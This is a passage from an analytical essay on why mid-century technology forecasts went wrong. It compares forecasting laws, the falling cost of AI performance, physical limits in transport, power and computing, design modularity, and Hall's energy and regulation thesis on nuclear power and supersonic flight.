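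Errors grew with the number of years between a forecast and its target date. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose linearly by about 2.5 per cent a year, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate. Accuracy depended far more on the technology than on the law used to forecast it. Forecasts for beer and refined sugar were among the most accurate.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when Moore's law predicted too much progress, Wright's law usually did too, and by a similar amount. Agreement between the two is therefore only weak evidence that either is right.

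Farmer and Lafond went further and worked out how large the errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock, and the shocks are permanent. A bad year does not get made up later, because the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. They estimated the trend from the most recent m yearly changes and forecast τ years ahead. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the average squared error, in units of K squared, is

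(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. With 20 years of data, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is about 4K for a forecast 10 years ahead and 6.7K for one 20 years ahead. With only five years of data, the error at 20 years is about 14K.

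Fast-improving technologies tend to have larger shocks. The cost of transistors fell at an exponential rate (k) of 50 per cent a year, and their K was 0.24. For black-and-white television sets, the rate was 7 per cent and K was 0.08. A 20-year forecast from 20 years of data would have predicted about a 22,000-fold fall in cost for transistors, with a typical error of a factor of five, and a fourfold fall for television sets, with a typical error of a factor of 1.7.

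The transistor forecast is much less precise but much more informative. Even if transistors had fallen short of it by a factor of five, they would have become 4,400 times cheaper, a far greater improvement than that of television sets. Actual errors were somewhat larger than the simple formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs, but Farmer and Lafond found that an adjusted version fitted the record well for forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

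That success applies to a favourable sample. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, among them nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol. This made sense for a study of technologies that improve, but a forecaster in 1960 could not have known which ones to leave out. Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break, but argue that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Their data do not include aircraft, so the break in the 1970s did not affect their results.

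The tests therefore support Albright's view that computing could be forecast from established trends. They offer much less support for forecasts of cheap nuclear power, because forecasters had only a few years of commercial reactor costs to extrapolate from.

### The falling cost of AI performance

Recent figures for AI are far above any measured rate for older technologies. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on a test had been falling about 13-fold a year. By their comparison, this is six times as fast as the fall in the cost of computing and 54 times as fast as the fall in the cost of electricity in the century up to 1973. The multiples make sense as ratios of k. A 13-fold yearly fall is a k of about 2.6, and dividing that by 54 gives about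 5 per cent a year for electricity.

The measure is the lowest price at which any available AI model reached a given score on one of five tests, which cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

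The figure measures the price of an answer, so it reflects cheaper chips, more efficient models and anything else that leads a company to charge less, including competition and willingness to lose money. It leaves out the cost of checking the answers. The price fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by 66 per cent a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. The detailed data in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) begin in 2023, although coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since late 2021. By Farmer and Lafond's reasoning, such a short record is a poor basis for a forecast decades ahead.

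Other researchers get lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites an earlier finding that the cost of success fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another.

Estimates disagree most when they measure different things. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected about 21,000 posted prices for AI models and calculated the trend in three ways. The price of the same model fell by about 10 per cent a year. After adjusting for the quality of the models on sale, prices roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models produce much more text while working through a problem, and customers pay for that text. The quality-adjusted rate also depends heavily on which tests are included. When Zhu excluded tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training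 data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly rate changed by two-thirds of its original value.

### Rates and usefulness

Estimates for older technologies also differ between studies. Koh and Magee's rate for energy stored per kilogram of battery is 2.8 per cent a year, from data that start in 1884. Triulzi and Magee's is 7 per cent, from data that start in 1970. Over 35 years, the lower rate gives a 2.6-fold improvement and the higher one nearly 12-fold. Kahn and Wiener's measure of computers also produces very high rates because it multiplies memory by speed. If each grows by 37 per cent a year, their product grows by 88 per cent.

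Products also change. A modern television does far more than one from 1950, so its price alone understates progress, and cleaner power stations cost more partly because they are cleaner. Even for current AI hardware, the rate of improvement depends on what is measured. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while a standard measure of computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

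These rates don't measure how much more useful a technology has become. At Koh and Magee's long-run rate, calculations per second would have risen about 30-million-fold in the 55 years between IBM's translation demonstration and the date Mullins's team gave for useful machine translation. For most of that time, people who needed a document translated got little benefit from the increase.

High test scores can mislead in a similar way. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

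## Physical limits and design as explanations

One explanation for the gap in improvement rates is that vehicles and power stations have to handle physical loads that engineers can't shrink. A vehicle has to move people, who are no lighter than they were in 1950, and a power station has to deliver enough energy to heat a house. Information has no comparable minimum size. A ledger, a punched card and a few thousand atoms can all hold the same number, so engineers can keep reducing the matter and energy a calculation uses. On this view, mid-century forecasters overrated transport and energy because those technologies were already close to physical limits, and underrated computation because it was still far from them. The easiest way to judge this theory is to look at a technology's headroom, meaning the number of times better it could get before it reached a physical limit.

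### The cost of going faster

The kinetic energy of a moving object is ½v² per kilogram, where v is its speed. At 250 metres a second (560 miles an hour), the cruising speed of a jet airliner, that is about 31 kilojoules. In low orbit, at 7,800 metres a second, it is about 30 megajoules, or about seven times what a kilogram of TNT releases. The spacecraft goes 31 times as fast as the airliner and needs nearly a thousand times the energy per kilogram.

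This energy would be cheap if a traveller could buy it from the mains. An 80-kilogram person in orbit has about 680 kilowatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what an American household uses in three weeks. The expense comes from having to carry the fuel. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the relevant formula, the rocket equation, in 1903:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

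To reach orbit, a rocket must be able to add about 9.4 kilometres a second of speed, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen and oxygen, among the best practical propellants, give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. The starting mass must therefore be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times the final mass. Propellant makes up 88 per cent of such a rocket at launch, and tanks and engines account for most of the rest. Each further 3 kilometres a second doubles the starting mass. Apollo 11 weighed about 2,900 tonnes at launch, and the capsule that returned weighed about 5 tonnes.

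Airliners don't need to reach orbit, but they have to push air aside. Drag is ½ρv²CA, where ρ is the density of the air, A is the aircraft's reference area and C depends on its shape. Power is force times speed, so the power needed to overcome drag is

power = ½ρCA × v³

Doubling the speed takes eight times the power. The journey lasts half as long, so it uses four times the energy.

Aircraft can escape much of this penalty by flying higher, where the air is thinner. In level flight, a plane is more efficient when its wings produce more lift for each unit of drag. A Boeing 747 gets about 17 units of lift per unit of drag, but Concorde got only about 7 at twice the speed of sound, because shock waves add drag that slower aircraft avoid. Concorde's engines were unusually efficient at that speed, which made up for part of this, but it still burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger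 as a 747.

The shock waves also reach the ground. An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns the pressure waves it makes, and these merge into a cone that trails behind it. People hear a bang as the cone passes, and since the cone follows the aircraft, everyone in a strip about fifty miles wide along its route hears it. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for about six months, and about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. Designers can soften the bang by changing an aircraft's shape, but they can't remove it, because the air must support the aircraft's weight. A supersonic airliner was therefore best suited to flights over oceans, which greatly reduced the number of routes it could serve.

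### How close steam plants were to the limit

The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 that the efficiency of a heat engine depends on the temperatures it runs between. In modern terms, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − (T cold ÷ T hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. A good power station of the 1960s used steam at about 540°C (813 kelvin) and cooling water at about 30°C (303 kelvin), which gives a limit of 63 per cent. The best stations already reached about 40 per cent. Even a perfect engine using the same steam would have produced only 1.6 times as much electricity from the same fuel, and the practical headroom was smaller, since a boiler supplies much of its heat while the water is still well below its final temperature.

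Most of the possible gain in steam engine efficiency had already happened. According to Koh and Magee, steam engines turned less than 1 per cent of their heat into work in 1700 and about 40 per cent in 2000, and the best plants had reached 40 per cent by the 1960s.

Hotter steam raises the limit, but slowly. The Eddystone station in Pennsylvania, which opened around 1960, was meant to use steam at 649°C. That raises the Carnot limit only from 63 to 67 per cent, and the heat and pressure were so hard on the metal that the operators later reduced both. Nuclear power was a step backwards in this respect, because water-cooled reactors produce steam at only around 285°C. The limit at that temperature is about 46 per cent, and the reactors typically achieve about 33 per cent.

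Engineers eventually got around the efficiency limit for steam with the combined-cycle plant. Modern versions burn gas at around 1,500°C in a turbine and use the hot exhaust to raise steam, and the best are more than 60 per cent efficient. A forecaster who treated the limit for steam as the limit for all fuel-burning power stations would have been too pessimistic, but not by much, since sixty years of work multiplied the best efficiency by only about 1.6.

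### The minimum energy of a calculation

Computers were much further from their physical limits. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it discards information. He pictured a bit as a particle in one of two hollows separated by a hump, with the left hollow standing for zero and the right for one. The command "restore to one" must leave the particle on the right, wherever it began.

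Someone who knew where the particle was could get it to the right side without losing any energy. They could leave it alone if it was already there, or push it over the hump from the left and recover the energy as it came down the other side. A computer normally applies the same push in both cases, so two starting states have to lead to one final state. That is impossible without friction, because the laws of motion also work in reverse, and one final state cannot lead back to two starting states. The process therefore needs some friction, which produces heat.

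Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Landauer noted that this was many orders of magnitude below the heat from any practically conceivable device.

The ENIAC drew about 150 kilowatts and did 5,000 additions a second, so each addition took 30 joules, enough to lift a kilogram three metres. It worked with ten-digit numbers, which hold about 33 bits each, and erasing 33 bits takes at least 10⁻¹⁹ joules. On that basis, the energy used per addition could fall by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁰ before reaching the physical limit.

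Engineers have used much of the room that physics allows for making computation more energy-efficient. By 2025 the most efficient supercomputers did about 70 billion operations per joule, two trillion times as many as the ENIAC, and each operation was harder than one of the ENIAC's additions. If each operation erases only a 64-bit number, physical limits still allow efficiency to improve by a factor of tens of millions.

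### Why smaller transistors were better in several ways

Computing progressed so fast because it had an unusually convenient route towards its physical limit, as well as plenty of headroom. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described this route in 1974, when they worked out the effects of shrinking every dimension of a transistor and lowering the voltage in the same proportion.

If a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink to 0.7 times their old values, it takes up 0.7², or about half, of its former area, so twice as many fit on a chip. Each transistor also switches about 1.4 times as fast, because signals travel a shorter distance and less charge has to move. The energy per switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage, so it falls to 0.7³, or about a third. Each transistor uses a third of the energy 1.4 times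 as often, so it needs about half the power. The chip therefore has twice as many transistors, running 40 per cent faster, and uses no more power than before.

An aircraft designer who wanted more speed had to give up fuel economy and quiet, whereas a chip designer could improve speed, density and energy use with the same change. Basnet and Magee (2016) make a similar comparison in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*. They calculate that computations per second in a given volume rise with the cube of the reduction in size, so features 10 per cent smaller give 37 per cent more computation. A blast furnace improves by getting bigger, because its capacity grows with its volume and its cost mainly with its surface area. A furnace 10 per cent larger in each direction gives only about 10 per cent more capacity per dollar. Combustion engines gain even less from size,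 because a bigger engine improves by losing less heat, and the improvement shrinks as the losses do.

Dennard scaling ended around 2005. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and lowering its switching threshold by a tenth of a volt lets roughly ten times as much through. By that time chips ran at about 1 volt, and manufacturers could not reduce the voltage much further without wasting power through leakage. Clock speeds had risen from under a million cycles a second in 1971 to more than 3 billion by 2004, but two decades later the fastest ordinary processors ran at only about 6 billion. Manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip and used them to do more things at once.

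This barrier was far from Landauer's limit. Switching a transistor in 2005 took about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, several hundred thousand times the minimum for erasing a bit. A forecaster who looked only at Landauer's limit would have had no warning that one of computing's main sources of progress was about to stop.

### Parts that affect other parts

Energy technology improved more slowly than information technology, and Koh and Magee's preferred explanation is that engineers can divide an information system into parts and improve each one separately, which is much harder with a machine that carries power. They do not think thermodynamic limits directly explain the gap, because rising efficiency gave engines an extra source of progress that has no exact counterpart in information processing. They also reject the idea that computing improved faster because it was younger, since the gap appears in every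 period for which they have data.

*Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2002) explains why mechanical systems are harder to build from independently designed parts than digital circuits are. The load from a propeller changes how the turbine driving it runs, so engineers have to design the two together. A logic gate draws so little power from the gate before it that it behaves the same way almost anywhere in a chip. Digital circuits also tolerate errors. A chip that uses 5 volts for a one can treat anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as a zero, but a jet engine's rotor will explode unless engineers balance it to within about a hundredth of 1 per cent.

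Mechanical parts also usually do several jobs each. The casing of a car's automatic transmission holds the fluid, carries loads, reduces noise and keeps the gears in position, so any change to it affects all four jobs. Using a separate part for each job would make the car too heavy. By Whitney's figures, 300 people could bring a microprocessor with 3 million parts from design to full production in three years (900 person-years), while an airliner with as many parts might take 5,000 people five years (25,000 person-years).

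*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) turned this idea into a mathematical model. In the model, a technology consists of many parts, each with its own cost, and changing one part changes the costs of d parts, including itself. Inventors pick a part at random, try new versions of it and of every part it affects, and keep the change only if the combined cost of those parts falls.

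Connections between parts slow improvement because changing one part also changes the parts connected to it, and their combined cost has to fall. Suppose every part's cost has already fallen to 0.1, and changing a part gives it a new random cost, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the change affects only that part, about one attempt in ten is an improvement. If it also gives two other parts new random costs, the three new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which happens about once in 220 attempts.

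The model leads to a formula of the same kind as Wright's law:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single part. If γ is 1 and every part affects only itself, each doubling of attempts halves the cost. If every part affects three parts, the cost falls by 21 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that studies of Wright's law often report. If every part affects six, it falls by 11 per cent. The total number of parts does not affect the long-run rate, which may be why chips with billions of transistors could keep improving.

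In real machines some parts have more connections than others, and the hardest ones to improve become bottlenecks. A machine with one bad bottleneck improves in large steps separated by long waits. The model ignores the fact that real engineers do not choose changes at random and can redesign a machine so that its parts affect each other less. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge both points, and say that γ is hard to measure independently.

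Basnet and Magee combined this model with their own calculations about size. In their version, a technology's improvement rate is

K × A ÷ d

where K is the growth rate of the stock of inventive ideas available to every field, A is how strongly performance responds to a change in size, and d is again the number of parts that each change affects. They put A at three to four times as high for chips as for engines, and suggest that d runs from 1 to perhaps 6. Multiplying the two ranges gives an 18- to 24-fold difference between the fastest and slowest technologies. The measured difference is about 22-fold, from 3 to 65 per cent a year. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the upper value of 6 is a guess.

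In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (2017), Basnet and Magee later tested the part of the theory about connections. They used patents to compare technologies as different as capacitors and medical scanners. They read 60 patents to find words that tend to appear when one part interferes with another, such as "undesirable" and "prevent", and settled on six. They counted these words in the patents for 27 technologies. Technologies whose patents used the words less often tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the count.

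That correlation accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in improvement rates. This gives the theory some support, but a word count is a crude measure of how machines work. For example, the word "problem" in a scanner patent might mean only that earlier scanners were slow. Singh and colleagues still describe the effects of size and connections as conjectures.

### Small units and large projects

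Unit size may matter too. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies built in small, repeated units, such as solar panels, with those built in large units, such as nuclear power stations. Costs generally fell faster for the small units with each doubling of total installed capacity, but the cost of nuclear power rose.

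Small, mass-produced technologies probably improve faster because their makers get more practice. A gigawatt of capacity takes one large reactor or about 2.5 million solar panels of 400 watts each. A manufacturer can change a panel, see how well it works and change it again within months, but a reactor's designers may wait a decade to learn whether an idea worked. In data on 350 electricity projects, Wilson and colleagues also found that cost overruns tended to be worse for larger nuclear, hydroelectric and fossil-fuel plants, while larger wind and solar projects were less prone to them because they consist of more copies of the same unit.

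Unit size explains about a third of the variation in how fast costs fell with each doubling. The usual measure mixes the benefit of practice with the savings from building larger units, which could have exaggerated the advantage of small units. Wilson and colleagues therefore also removed the effect of size and calculated how much costs fell with each doubling in the number of units. They found about as strong a relationship with unit size.

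This finding fits several of the mid-century forecasts. Concorde's makers had only a handful of aircraft to learn from, and a lunar base would have been a single project, whereas chip manufacturers could learn from millions of copies. But small units don't guarantee fast progress. Factories have made candles and batteries in huge numbers for more than a century, and both have improved by only about 3 per cent a year. Wind turbines are thousands of times larger than solar panels, yet the two improved at almost the same rate between about 1970 and 2010. Small units also can't always replace large ones, as Wilson and colleagues point out with the example of long-distance flights.

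### Does headroom predict progress?

Comparing a few technologies directly shows how loosely headroom and progress are related.

| Measure | Early figure | Physical limit | Headroom | Later gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the best steam plants | 40% in the 1960s | 63% with the same steam | 1.6 times | About 1.2 times |
| Energy for one calculation | 30 joules in 1946 | 10⁻¹⁹ joules | 3 × 10²⁰ times | 2 × 10¹² times |
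| Heat from a kilogram of fuel | 30 megajoules from coal | 80 million megajoules from uranium | 2.7 million times | Over 100,000 times in reactors |
| Speed of airliners | 250 metres a second | The speed of light | 1.2 million times | None, apart from Concorde |

Steam plants were close to their physical limits and could improve only a little, while computing was very far from its limits and improved enormously. If these were the only examples, distance from physical limits would seem to predict improvement very well.

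Nuclear power's failure to make electricity cheap is hard to explain by physical limits alone. Uranium can in principle release millions of times as much heat per kilogram as coal. Ordinary reactors release only about 5 per cent of that, which is still over 100,000 times as much as coal gives. But fuel was only a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity, so getting more heat from each kilogram could do little to lower the price.

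The speed of light is more than a million times the speed of an airliner, so it doesn't explain why airliners stopped getting faster. They stopped because fuel use and noise rise steeply near the speed of sound. Forecasters learn more from how such drawbacks change as a technology improves than from its distance to the final limit. Computing happened to look promising by both measures until about 2005, because it was far from its final limit and smaller transistors also used less power.

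Progress can also stop and restart while the physics stays the same, as it did with launch costs. Fuel has always been a small part of the price of a launch, so there was plenty of room for savings in 1970. Launches remained very expensive for about four decades, then became much cheaper once SpaceX began landing and reusing its boosters. The rocket equation, which applied throughout, explains why a lunar base was hard to supply, but not why the United States stopped flying to the Moon in 1972.

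Physical limits also can't explain why forecasts of thinking machines were far too early, since these forecasts relied on the same hardware as the forecasts of fast calculation. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a machine with human abilities was clearly possible in principle when Simon predicted one for 1985, but nobody knew how to write the program. Room for improvement makes progress possible but doesn't show that it will happen, so physical limits support a firm forecast only when a technology has no room left to improve.

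### What a forecaster could have known in 1960

Forecasters could have looked up the physics of transport and steam. Carnot's result was more than a century old, the rocket equation was 57 years old, and military pilots had been making sonic booms since the late 1940s. A few minutes' work with the formulas would have cast serious doubt on Stine's curve of ever-increasing speed, but it would not have ruled out supersonic airliners, a lunar base or Langmuir's vacuum tube, which were all possible but expensive.

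The corresponding facts about computers were newer but public. On 29 December 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman told the American Physical Society that he could see nothing in physical law to stop engineers from making computer elements enormously smaller. He suggested wires 10 or 100 atoms across but said he knew no practical way to make them. A Caltech magazine printed his talk two months later as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960). According to the Kavli Foundation's *Feynman's Vision*, the talk became famous only in the 1990s, when researchers were already building things on that scale.

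Specialists had also been discussing the minimum energy of computation before Landauer's paper. Landauer recalls in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding* (1994) that during the 1950s people commonly assumed every step of a calculation must use about kT of energy. Von Neumann seems to have held a version of this view, although the published account of it appeared only in 1966, nine years after his death. The assumption was wrong, because only discarding information necessarily dissipates energy. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle avoid discarding any by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. Landauer had thought this impractical, and took months to accept Bennett's argument.

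The mistake hardly mattered for forecasting. With or without Bennett's correction, computers in 1960 used at least a billion times more energy than the supposed minimum, so the limit was too far away to affect any forecast for 2000. Nobody in 1960 had a good reason to think that engineers would get so much closer to it. Moore's estimate came in 1965 and Dennard's scaling rule in 1974, and Ware, like Kahn and Wiener, made the most accurate forecasts of computing power by extending recent trends. Physical limits would have been more useful as a check on such trends. A forecaster could have used them to see that computing had room for decades of rapid growth, while the efficiency of steam plants did not.

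Even so, knowing the physics did not prevent bad forecasts. Von Neumann, who understood both computers and nuclear energy as well as almost anyone, thought that energy might be free within a few decades. J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and writer on nanotechnology, argues that the failed forecasts were mainly for energy-intensive technologies, but whether energy had to remain expensive depended on economics and politics as much as physics.

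## Energy supply, cost, regulation and demand as explanations

Hall begins his case in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018, revised 2021) with a graph of American energy use. By his account, energy use per person grew about 2 per cent a year from George Washington's time to Jimmy Carter's, then levelled off in the 1970s at roughly 10 kilowatts, enough to keep a hundred 100-watt bulbs lit day and night. Hall calls the earlier growth trend the Henry Adams curve, after the historian who noticed that the world's coal output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900.

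Hall argues that forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s relied on the curve, usually without saying so. Some evidence supports him. The post *When people say things like “we were promised flying cars”* reproduces a 1959 advertisement from the Los Angeles Times that took for granted both a higher standard of living and the extra electricity it would need. Government planners made the same assumption in their numerical forecasts. The Interior Department forecast that the United States would use 201 exajoules of energy in 2000, but the real figure was about 105. If energy use per person had kept rising by 2 per cent a year after 1972, with the population growing as it actually did, the figure would have been about 175. The end of that growth therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the department's error.

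On this account, technologies that needed much more energy per user, such as flying cars and lunar bases, failed when that energy did not become available, while computers and pocket telephones needed little and did well. Hall blames the shortfall on people rather than physics. He thinks nuclear fission could have replaced coal and oil, but regulators made reactors too expensive, and lawsuits and certification rules made small aircraft too expensive as well. He attributes both to "ergophobia", his name for a fear of using energy, which he traces to a generation that grew up comfortable and sought status in crusades against industry. He also thinks that central government funding let established scientists deny support to new ideas. Money and talent moved into computing, which advanced faster as a result.

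Some of the arithmetic around the thesis is wrong. The economist Robin Hanson, who agrees with Hall, estimates on the blog Overcoming Bias that Americans would now use about 30 times as much energy each if the trend had continued. But 50 years of growth at 2 per cent would multiply use per person by only 2.7. A factor of 30 needs 7 per cent a year, which is Hall's figure for all the usable energy in the country and includes population growth and better efficiency. Hall also calculates that the American economy would be twice its size without the cost of lawsuits, which he puts at 2 per cent of national income. *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, a favourable review from The Roots of Progress, concedes the objection that saving 2 per cent once is different from growing 2 per cent faster every year. Only the faster growth would double the economy, and it would take 35 years.

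### Who rated the predictions

Hall tested his idea on predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, the three novelists whom Arb Research later scored. His list has 28 technologies, according to *Book Review* (2022), including nuclear rockets, videophones and travel at 1,000 miles an hour for a cent a mile. Hall himself rated how fully each technology had been achieved, as a percentage, and a chart in the book plots technologies' success against the energy they need. *How is progress correlated with energy intensity?* quotes his finding that how far a technology fell short was "strongly correlated with its energy intensity".

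Hall already had a theory when he scored the forecasts, which makes him a poor judge of it, and some of his scores look generous. His 150 per cent for the global library is reasonable, but he also gave home robots 90 per cent when the only common one was a vacuum cleaner. A stricter judge would have counted home robots as a failure that needed very little energy. Some technologies are also hard to classify by energy use. A communications satellite runs on a few kilowatts but reaches orbit on a rocket, so it could count as a success for either low-energy or high-energy technology.

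The comparison becomes less precise as other people repeat it. *The Dystopia We Fear Is Keeping Us From the Utopia We Deserve* (Klein 2023), a New York Times column, lists mRNA vaccines and Wikipedia among the low-energy marvels that arrived. Hardly anybody forecast either in 1960, so they aren't evidence that forecasts of low-energy technology came true.

Albright's eight judges provide a better check on Hall's theory, because they scored Kahn and Wiener's list without it in mind. Predictions about computing and communication scored far higher than those in every other field, whether or not the field used much energy. If energy were the main obstacle, predictions about health, biotechnology and daily life should have done roughly as well as those about computers. The result fits the half of Hall's claim that concerns computers, but it counts against the idea that forecasts failed in proportion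 to the energy the predicted technologies required.

### Which came first

The timing also counts against Hall's explanation. *J. Storrs Hall is impatient* (2023), a critical but friendly review, repeats his observation that airliners stopped getting faster around 1960. Energy use per person kept growing for more than a decade after that. The American space budget peaked in 1966, and reactor construction costs started rising in the late 1960s. A break in energy use in the 1970s can't have caused any of these changes, although it may have made recovery harder.

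Technological progress before World War II did not depend on rising energy use. Americans used about as much energy per person in 1940 as in 1920, counting firewood. In those two decades, engineers developed the modern airliner, electronic television and the first working jet engines.

The lack of new machines may have held down energy use, rather than the reverse. People use energy to run machines, so a country without flying cars will use less than a country with them. The American shortfall of 70 exajoules in 2000 equals about 7,000 litres of petrol per person, more than three times what a typical car burned in a year. Cheap fuel alone would not have raised consumption that much, because somebody would first have had to invent, build and sell the machines to use it.

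### Price, danger and missing knowledge

The simplest rival explanation is that energy became expensive. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74 and more than doubled again at the end of the decade. These increases explain why growth in energy use per person stopped when it did, but they don't explain as well why it never resumed. By 1998 oil was about as cheap, after inflation, as it had been before the embargo, yet Americans still used slightly less energy per person than in 1973. By then they had better-insulated houses and more efficient cars and refrigerators, which they kept when the price fell.

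Americans were also spending more of their money on things that need little energy. Around 1970 they began to spend more on services than on goods. The economics writer Noah Smith, reviewing Hall's book in Asia Times, notes that American income per person has grown by 40 per cent since 2000 while energy use per person has fallen. Smith thinks people with enough food, space and transport may want other things next, such as health care and entertainment. He agrees with Hall that the energy plateau held back physical technology, but thinks it held back prosperity less.

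In an essay about a decade earlier, Smith had offered a different reason why the predicted future didn't arrive. He argued that science-fiction machines would be plausible if people could carry the energy of uranium in a car or a pocket. But anything that stores so much energy can also do enormous harm, so no government would let ordinary people own it, even though navies run reactors in submarines.

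The danger of individuals owning nuclear material may explain why atomic cars never appeared, but it doesn't explain why nuclear electricity stayed expensive, because power stations keep their reactors behind fences. Small amounts of nuclear material did reach the public. In the 1970s, surgeons implanted plutonium-powered pacemakers, apparently without harm.

Other forecasts failed because people lacked the necessary knowledge. Hall works on nanotechnology in the strict sense of building things atom by atom, which he thinks will need huge amounts of power. Large factories might, but a laboratory demonstration would not, and nobody has yet demonstrated a system that could make general products. In medicine, too, a lack of knowledge rather than the cost of energy has kept researchers from stopping ageing. McCluskey's review *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018) accepts much of Hall's case but doubts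 that hostility to energy can explain the lack of progress in nanotechnology.

### Why reactors became more expensive

Nuclear power is Hall's strongest example. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* quotes his claim that the cost of reactors fell by about 25 per cent with each doubling of capacity in the 1950s and 1960s, and then rose steeply. The later rise is real, but the early fall is probably exaggerated, since manufacturers sold some of those plants below cost to win customers.

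Regulation caused a good deal of the increase in the cost of building American nuclear plants. In 1971 a federal court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the Atomic Energy Commission had to assess the environmental effects of its decisions. The commission stopped licensing plants for 18 months while it wrote new rules. Regulators added further requirements after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They often applied these to plants already under construction, so builders had to tear out and redo finished work.

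Delay then raised the cost further, because a utility pays interest on a half-built reactor that earns nothing. McCluskey cites an estimate that construction time rose from 7 years in 1971 to 12 in 1980 and that this roughly doubled the final cost, though he notes that high inflation exaggerates the increase. With no inflation and interest at 5 per cent, a five-year delay adds interest equal to 28 per cent of the money already spent (1.05⁵ = 1.28), which is enough to make a competitive plant uncompetitive.

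Costs had been rising for years before President Carter created the Department of Energy in 1977, the year to which the same review on Astral Codex Ten dates the trouble. The department also did not license reactors. Other causes had nothing to do with regulators. Utilities ordered reactors several times larger than any they had operated, each with its own design. When growth in electricity demand slowed after 1973, some utilities stretched out construction because they no longer needed the power.

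Radiation rules can save lives and still make reactors unaffordable, so their effect on cost doesn't settle whether they were justified. Hall compares American radiation limits to a speed limit of one mile an hour, arguing that nobody has firmly linked cancer to doses a hundred times higher. But small risks are hard to detect, and a 2023 study of some 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that cancer deaths rose with dose.

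### The ban on supersonic flight over land

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency was concerned about sonic booms, not speed itself. Researchers could not identify a boom level that people would accept, and the technology to monitor and control booms was too limited to enforce one, so the agency prohibited all flight faster than sound except authorised flights such as tests. It noted at the time that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

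The FAA's ban on civil supersonic flight over land came too late to explain the failure of the first supersonic airliners. Congress had cancelled the American design in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973, before the rule took effect. Airlines could expect a ban because the FAA had proposed one in 1970, but hardly any wanted to fly supersonically even over the oceans, where they remained free to do so.

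The rule probably did more harm later. Because it limited speed and not noise, a manufacturer that made a quieter aircraft still gained no right to fly it over land at supersonic speed. The FAA proposed noise standards for supersonic aircraft around airports in 1990 and withdrew them in 1994, saying it needed more research.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land. The agency issued a formal proposal on 2 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, and Congress was considering a bill on the subject. The proposal would allow supersonic flight if the boom's pressure at the ground stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. The FAA aims to finish this rule and a second one on noise by mid-2027, and the ban remains in force until then.

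Pilots can meet the limit by flying only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels at about 295 metres a second in the cold air at cruising height, compared with about 340 near the ground. Shock waves bend upwards as they enter the warmer air, and if the aircraft is flying slower than 340 metres a second, they turn back before reaching the ground. In still air the maximum speed is therefore about 1.15 times the local speed of sound, which is 35 per cent faster than an ordinary airliner but far slower than Concorde.

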